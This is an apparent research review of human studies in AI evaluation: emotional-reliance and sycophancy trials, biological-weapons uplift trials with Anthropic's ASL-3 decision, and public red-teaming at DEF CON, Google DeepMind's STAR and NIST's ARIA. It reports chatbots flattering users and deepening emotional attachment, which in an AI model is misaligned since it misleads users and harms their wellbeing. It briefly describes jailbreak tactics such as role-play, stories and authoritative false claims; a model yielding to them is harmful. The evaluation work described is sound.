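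Clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the AI grader did. On the emotional reliance test, the grader found that unacceptable replies fell by 95%, from 49.3% with the August version of GPT-5 to 2.4% with the new model. Clinicians compared 507 replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. One would expect the clinicians' figure to be larger, because OpenAI considered GPT-4o worse than the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations, or the grader may have been more lenient. OpenAI estimated a reduction of about 80% in real use.

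All of these figures describe ChatGPT's replies, not their effects on users. Someone who reads a kind suggestion to phone a friend may phone one, ignore the advice or move to a chatbot that doesn't make such suggestions. OpenAI could study these effects by randomly giving consenting volunteers the old or the new version for a few months and asking about their relationships and their dependence on the chatbot.

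In a trial at AISI, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. An automated filter checked every reply, and the researchers later judged only 0.09% of replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these.

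Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the group who had chatted about hobbies such as gardening or football. More than 60% followed advice even when it was about something consequential or hard to undo. But Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit to wellbeing. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, and the difference at the follow-up was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). GPT-4o would have done well on a test of whether its advice was safe, but such a test would not have measured whether the advice improved users' wellbeing.

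The trial can't show that AI advice is useless, because the hobby group also talked to an AI and often got advice from it. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. A single conversation with members of the general public is weak evidence about someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot every night.

### Attachment without benefit

AISI studied longer use in two trials with 3,534 people, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

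The researchers wanted to vary how strongly the AI sought a relationship, much as a drug trial varies the dose. They used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal calculations that corresponds to friendly, personal behaviour. While the model was writing, they shifted its calculations along this direction:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the AI joked, claimed feelings and confided in the user, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Participants could not talk the AI out of this behaviour as easily as they might have if the researchers had used only written instructions.

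On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over time. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future.

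At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Participants in this trial were about twice as likely to do so as those in the other trial, who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social contact. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm over a month, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed. Phang and colleagues had found that the strongest signs of attachment were concentrated in a small group.

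Kirk and colleagues looked for such a group by identifying people who came to like the AI less but were increasingly sad to leave it. They calculated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person would show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Overall, 23% of participants showed the pattern, so most of those who did would probably have shown it with a colder AI too. The pattern is much milder than what a doctor would call addiction.

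The most worrying result for companies is that attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, because people found the most intense versions off-putting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same behaviour and put the typical 2025 release at about 0.28, with scores trending upward. A company that made its next model somewhat friendlier would move it closer to the peak.

These findings give some support to tests like OpenAI's because they show that the way an AI talks affects how attached people become. A test that catches overly intimate replies therefore measures a cause of the problem. But colder replies did not improve people's wellbeing over the month either.

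### Flattery over several weeks

In 2026 researchers also began to study the effects of sycophancy over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. One of the researchers works at AISI. Participants discussed personal dilemmas 12 times with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group had no AI. The dilemmas involved choices where automatic agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

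Participants who used the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI, but they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and would be easy to miss in one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

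Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles. Most (54.6%) chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Letting users pick their chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

People's sense of closeness to a chatbot seems to depend more on repeated use than on the personal information it has about them. This finding comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions had access to earlier conversations or to the person's answers to a long questionnaire. However, the researchers randomly assigned access to this information, but not the amount of use. Everyone talked to an AI for five days, so part of the change over time could come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

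During a pilot with 119 people, the same team at Google DeepMind noticed that the AI sometimes made conversations more emotional than the participants had made them. The team fixed this for the main study by changing the AI's instructions. A test of single replies could miss this kind of problem.

### Research, lawsuits and the press

OpenAI had reasons besides research to act in 2025. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led the company to publish its plans earlier than intended. It admitted that safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might at first give a suicidal user a helpline number but, many messages later, give an answer that broke the company's rules. Kirk and colleagues write that lawsuits after the deaths of young users spurred urgent reforms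 to safeguards. At least one such lawsuit came before OpenAI published its research. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 NBC News report on a suit that blamed Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, for a teenager's suicide.

The timing favours this explanation. OpenAI had its own data on emotional dependence by March 2025 and still released the April update without testing for it. It added the new tests only after a public failure and the reported deaths. It might also have written them without the MIT trial, since it had clinicians to advise it.

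Other evidence points to the research. OpenAI was working on emotional reliance before the failed update, and it says that its October definition builds on its earlier work, which very probably includes the studies with MIT. OpenAI's choice to test for emotional reliance is also evidence, though fairly weak. Press reports and lawsuits concentrated on suicide and delusions, so a company reacting only to them could have tested only for those, but some of the coverage was also about attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 New York Times article whose headline describes ChatGPT as the friend in whom a suicidal teenager confided.

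Most likely, the research helped OpenAI define emotional reliance and recognise it in conversations, while the failed update and the reported deaths made testing for it urgent. OpenAI has not said how much each contributed, but it now tests for a harm that its standard tests did not cover before.

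## Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

AI companies listed biological weapons as a danger well before they listed emotional reliance. By July 2025, every safety framework from a leading developer mentioned biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The main fear is that a model could help someone with little training make a weapon that has so far required specialists.

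### What a quiz score leaves out

Companies usually begin by asking a model questions about biology. One leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. Such a score shows that the model can answer expert-level questions, but not that an untrained person could do more with its help.

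Experts write the quiz questions in precise technical language, but a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then carry out the advice by hand. Part of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. The novice might also find the same information with a search engine, in which case the model adds nothing. A quiz can also understate the help a novice could get, because it often allows the model only one answer, while a determined person could question several models for weeks.

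An uplift trial avoids these problems by testing the person and the model together, against a comparison group that has only the internet. Ideally, the graders don't know who used AI. Companies often report uplift as the ratio of the two groups' scores.

### Early trials with no significant difference

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early comparison by the research institute RAND. Small teams played attackers and wrote plans, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model. Experts rated the plans' viability on a nine-point scale. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with another model scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25), according to a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*.

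Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the trial had only 15 teams, of several types, and used models from the summer of 2023. They give the overall p-value as 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in 64% of such trials. With so few teams, one unusually able group could noticeably shift the result.

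OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Participants worked individually on written research tasks, typically for about three hours. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale of accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

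Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organisations might have overstated their results. RAND had concluded that language models don't increase the risk of an attack, although its study looked only at written plans. Walsh also pointed out that the same differences could have been statistically significant with more participants.

### How a small trial misses a real effect

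The probability that a trial will detect an effect that really exists is its statistical power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 20% complete it with AI. The model doubles their chance of success, which any risk assessor would want to know. A trial with 50 people in each group would see about five successes in one and ten in the other. The standard error of the difference is

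√(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points

To be statistically significant, the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 13.9 points. The true difference is only 10 points, so the trial will usually fall short. Its power is roughly

power = Φ(true difference / standard error − 1.96) = Φ(10 / 7.1 − 1.96) = 29%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. About seven in ten such trials would report "no significant difference" for a model that doubles novices' success. With 200 people in each group, the standard error halves and the power rises to 81%.

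OpenAI's comparisons had about 25 people in each group. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could have detected only very large effects and warned against relying on statistical significance alone. Its trial and RAND's are therefore decent evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform people's ability to plan an attack, but only weak evidence that the models gave no help.

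### Anthropic's trial and the decision of May 2025

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Under the rules it applied in 2025, a model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not established that the model was far enough below that threshold. The second condition matters for small trials because an unclear result counts in favour of more protection.

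Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
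|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All participants made critical errors in their plans. The company had run the same trial on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the ratio was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible given the size of the groups. Anthropic doesn't explain what its ± figures stand for. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4 ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8, while the interval for Sonnet 4 is roughly 1.2 to 2.5,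 entirely below it. If the figures are standard errors, the intervals are much wider.

The upper limit of 5 was less useful because this trial could not have reached it. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have given a ratio of only 4.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 with its ordinary protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the stricter measures, which include automated real-time filters on questions and answers and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. The company called them a precaution because it hadn't determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had performed significantly better in the trials than Google search and earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter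 Safeguards at Anthropic*).

A human study therefore had a documented role in a decision about safeguards, and its result was compared with a stated threshold. The study was not the only reason for the decision. Deloitte's experts also questioned Claude for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, and the model's scores on automated virology tasks had risen. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also begun preparing the protections before it finished Opus 4 because it expected one of its next models to need them.

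Automated tests alone would have made the decision harder. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that models had already reached the top of the range on most public biology benchmarks. Anthropic had the same problem with a virology test. Even its previous model beat the experts on it, so the test could no longer show which of two new models was more dangerous.

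### Novices at a computer

In 2026 two much larger studies, both using models from around mid-2025, seemed to give opposite answers. Researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), entirely on computers. Novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems and had up to 13 hours for some of them. The control group could use the internet but no AI.

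With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. Either figure is a large uplift. AI helped on seven of the eight problem sets. For the other set, the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so the control group did not have to find it.

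The study had few participants for the amount of data it collected. Ten people without a science background answered most of the question sets over two months, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Another 47 people with a science or engineering background did the programming tasks, typically one each, and the researchers assigned these tasks at random.

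Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so the comparison favors the novices. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one set, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. Some participants apparently made a good answer worse, or never got the best answer out of the model. A company that tested only people using the models would have underestimated what the models could do on these tasks.

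### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who can write a correct answer may still be unable to do the work it describes in a laboratory. Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and basic tasks, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI, so there was little room for Claude to help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use the internet with or without OpenAI's o1. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI had succeeded, compared with three of the five without it. Even if all five AI users had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers also helped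 anyone who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues observed that, in early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They argue that studies like theirs should aim to explain how AI helps or hinders people, because people differ too much for formal significance tests to work well. Watching novices can reveal which step stops them, but it can't give an assessor a reliable estimate of how many more people would succeed with AI.

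*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, with 153 participants. They were recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly chose 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had only the internet. The participants received safety training and four hours of practice with AI, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

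The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial had little statistical power because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

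Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant in the full sample. On one task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main result, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right.

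This estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome, but it is less reliable because the analysis was not planned in advance. The upper end may be the most useful figure for a risk assessment. It suggests that for these people, tasks and models, AI probably did not triple the chance of success. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate for AI in general.

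### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

The models explain little of the difference, because participants in both studies had OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among their options. The tasks differed far more, since a novice at a computer can copy a model's whole answer, while a novice in a laboratory has to do the work by hand, and a model that only reads and writes text can't physically help. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

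The way researchers score success matters too. A written plan earns marks for each good part, whereas a laboratory sequence can fail at any step. Suppose a sequence has ten independent steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If AI raises the chance to 95% on two of the steps and doesn't help with the rest, the overall chance becomes

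0.8⁸ × 0.95² = 15%

Grading only those two steps would show a clear improvement, but detecting any improvement in the finished result alone would require a very large trial.

Novices also struggled to use the models well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, and the models often gave wrong advice on one task that required precise technical choices. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Better training in using AI or a better model might have changed the outcome.

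Computer-based and laboratory trials therefore address different parts of the question. Good plans would matter more to an attacker who could recruit someone with laboratory skills than to one working alone. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users, only a year after RAND reported no significant difference.

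### Human trials in company reports of 2026

By July 2025, only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, had reported a human uplift trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That count apparently left out OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4. At least two companies used such trials in 2026.

Anthropic has continued to compare successive models. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which people using that model averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Counting critical errors as well is useful because a plan can score well overall and still contain a mistake that makes it fail.

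Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants made a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Others planned only once, either with the model or without it. This let the researchers distinguish help in writing a new plan from help in improving an old one. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time. Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as a specialist teacher's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues state that the findings informed decisions about safeguards and deployment, but they don't specify what changed.

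Researchers may now also need to study people with more expertise than novices. In a report covered by the American broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well below the point of helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that for its current models the evidence "is no longer certain". Trials with undergraduates can't show whether current models would help such a user. Trained biologists are harder to recruit, and since they can already do much of the work unaided, a trial would need harder tasks to leave room for AI to improve their performance.

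### Secret AI use, weak incentives and outdated models

Keeping a control group from using AI is hard. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's success rises to 25% and the measured uplift shrinks from 20 points to 15. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites on the devices they supplied and asked participants afterwards whether they had used AI. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

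How researchers pay participants affects both effort and cheating. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to try as hard as a real attacker would. A bonus would encourage effort but also make secret AI use more tempting, so researchers who offer one need stricter monitoring.

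Models also change faster than researchers can publish. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Two new models came out during the trial, and the researchers let participants use them. This was realistic, but the trial therefore did not test one fixed set of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version and keeping a detailed record of it. Readers can then still interpret an old result, though it describes an old model. If researchers also keep their tasks and grading rules, they can repeat the trial on a newer model.

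*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines under five principles, four about validity and one about openness. It draws partly on interviews that other researchers held with 16 people who had run uplift trials. For new claims that AI causes an effect, it sets a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to prevent false alarms. In the invented trial with 200 people in each group, this would cut the power from 81% to about 51%. The stricter level fits risk assessment badly, because missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm for an assessor who wants to rule out a danger. The guidelines' advice to report the size of an effect with its confidence interval is more useful for ruling out a danger.

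McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard with a checklist of what companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests. The items include which results would rule a danger in or out, how well the graders agreed with one another, and how long the company had to interpret the results before release. The main checklist covers automated benchmarks, and an appendix offers preliminary guidance on human trials. Anthropic's 2025 report gave its thresholds, but not how closely Deloitte's graders agreed.

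Some details of these trials could help an attacker, so companies can't publish everything. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company show the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in its report. Readers still wouldn't see the tasks, but they would know that someone outside the company had seen them.

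## Testing AI with members of the public

The novices in the biology trials worked on tasks that researchers had chosen. Other projects ask members of the public to look for an AI system's failures, or to use the system for everyday purposes, such as planning a meal, while researchers record what goes wrong.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) argues for testing at three levels. Capability evaluation tests the model on its own. Human interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use it, which depends on who they are, what they want and where they are. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on institutions, the economy or society, some of which appear only when very many people use a system.

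With misinformation, for example, a capability evaluation can show how often a model gives false answers, but researchers need a user study to find out whether people believe those answers, and data on a whole society to find out whether trust in public media has fallen. None of the projects below measured effects on a whole society, because tests with a few thousand people over a few days can't show them.

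### Two thousand people at a hacker convention

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make eight language models misbehave. The organisers were AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury. Their press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House backed the event. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written on behalf of the White House's science office, describes it as the first public assessment of its kind.

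*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* describes a contest in which participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks covering factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. The winners received an expensive graphics card.

The organisers published their analysis in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary. Some of the most successful tricks in the more than 17,000 conversations looked like ordinary use. Participants asked the model to play a role or write a story, or they spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with something false. The organisers concluded that an innocent user who mentions their beliefs may get the answer they want to hear instead of a correct one. OpenAI had to withdraw a model for a similar fault two years after the challenge. The models' replies were usually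 about as harmful as what the participant had written, and did not push people towards more extreme views.

These findings describe language models in general. The published conversations don't identify which company's model gave each answer. The models also weren't comparable, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with additional safeguards. The conversations don't show how often the models fail in normal use, because the participants were trying to make them fail. The analysts included employees of Google and Cohere, which both had models in the contest, although the organisers say the analysis was independent.

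The organisers shared data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, as Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. In their summary, the organisers suggest that developers could use the conversations as a benchmark, but they name no developer that changed a model, a test or a release decision because of the event.

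### Matching judges to the people a harm concerns

Google DeepMind researchers later used the DEF CON conversations as a comparison for a more controlled method. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave testers detailed instructions instead of a free choice. In January 2024, 225 paid testers held 8,360 written conversations with one of the company's models. The instructions for each conversation combined up to five elements:

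- the rule that the model should break
- how hard to push
- what kind of use to imitate, such as a search for information
- a topic, which the tester chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, such as Black women

Two other participants then judged on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and gave their reasons. If the conversation targeted a demographic group, the judges normally belonged to it. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person with a matching background read the conversation and both sets of reasons before rating it. The researchers kept all three ratings.

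To test whether judges' group membership mattered, they also gave some conversations to judges from outside the targeted group. For hate speech, members of the group thought the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders (p < 0.01). For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports the combined result inconsistently. It gives the group members' rate as 45%, but the outsiders' rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither figure for outsiders fits the separate results, where their rate was 41% both times, so the combined rate should also be 41%. The hate speech comparison is safer to rely on.

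The judges' reasons help explain the gap. Group members objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders objected more often when the model left a user's offensive remark unchallenged, and they were more inclined to accept a disclaimer or a refusal as good enough. Judges also disagreed, for reasons unrelated to identity, about whether a fictional story can break a rule against stereotypes and whether to blame the model when a tester had tricked it. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.50.

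A higher rate of objections doesn't prove that group members judge more accurately, because there was no correct answer to compare their judgments with. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the targets of hate speech have the stronger claim to decide what counts as hateful. This is reasonable if a company wants to know whether its model will hurt those people. It is less decisive if the company wants to know whether the model broke a written rule, since the two groups may have read the rule differently.

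Matching the attackers to the targeted group made no detectable difference to their success. Testing random combinations showed that the model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped output about one race or one gender than another, but was more likely to do so about some combinations of the two, particularly some groups of women of colour. Broader tests might miss this problem.

The researchers also sorted similar-sized samples of conversations from several sources into 20 topics. DEF CON participants had focused on the model's training, passwords and personal data, while STAR's testers had mostly covered the subjects in their instructions. Neither group spent much time on advice and recommendations, which made up 30% of the real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory but only 1.3% of the STAR sample and 0.4% of the DEF CON sample. Many of the flagged answers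 may have been annoying rather than dangerous, but a company that relied on red teaming alone would have seen few like them.

Weidinger and colleagues tested their employer's model against its safety policy, so their results could easily have reached the people responsible for the model. They don't report that anyone changed the model or its risk assessment.

### NIST tests chatbots with spoilers and recipes

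The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in 2024. Technical.ly reported that about 20 people, including social and cognitive scientists, would work on it, none of them full-time.

Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The three tasks were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around somebody's diet, and giving travel advice. NIST tested applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer typically sent scripted questions. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes and then answered questions such as how helpful it was and whether they would cook the recommended meal.

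Red teaming and field testing belong to the human interaction level of the 2023 framework. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions workforce effects only as something the programme might examine later.

The tasks stood in for more serious risks. According to the instructions in NIST's full report (2025), a spoiler represented private or dangerous information, a recipe that ignored an allergy represented harms of personalisation such as bias, and an invented landmark represented confident false statements. Using stand-ins makes testing safe and cheap, but the external validity of the results is doubtful. Developers train models specifically to withhold instructions for weapons, so an application that reveals the end of a television series might still withhold those instructions.

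### How the pilot calculated a risk score

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the scoring for three of the applications, which drew on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and expert annotations of 196 sessions. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combined the answers in steps. They averaged the answers to each question, then the questions answered by experts and those answered by testers, and then these two results. (For field testing they used medians in the first two steps.) The overall score is the highest of the three types of test:

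overall risk = max(model testing, red teaming, field testing)

In field testing of the television application, the experts' score was 3.58 and the testers' was 5.00. The average, 4.29, was the highest of the three results and therefore the overall score.

| | Travel advice | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
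| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score is cautious, because good results on the other tests can't hide a serious problem. It also means the least reliable test can determine the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 came from a small number of scripted exchanges. Averaging the three tests would have given the meal planner 4.2 and the television application 3.4, reducing the gap between them from 2.0 points to 0.8. Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications, since the scores have no margins of error. Each application also had a different task, so nobody can tell whether the model or the task caused a difference in scores.

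People who used the meal planner were fairly happy with it (2.03), but experts who read the same type of session found more problems (3.56). An assessor who collected only satisfaction ratings would therefore have thought the meal planner safer than the experts did. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems, but also that the scripted questions may not have resembled real meal planning. For the television application, testers were more critical than experts.

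NIST's annotators had trouble applying even simple rules. When they judged whether an application had broken one, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

### Does ARIA continue?

In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems during a two-day ARIA red-teaming exercise in Arlington, Virginia. NIST never released the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirmed that the report on the exercise never appeared and hinted that the change of government in January 2025 was the reason.

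The programme still existed in 2026, at least formally. In May NIST reorganised a consortium of outside organisations and assigned one of its groups to help develop a tool kit for use with ARIA. The announcement does not mention a second round of testing. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the reorganisation as part of a move away from "safety" under President Trump, and notes that the consortium has never published records of its meetings or achievements.

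NIST's newer work takes other approaches. In July 2026 it described a programme that tests models on hidden data (NIST, 2026). In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. NIST's announcement of the draft did not mention ARIA.

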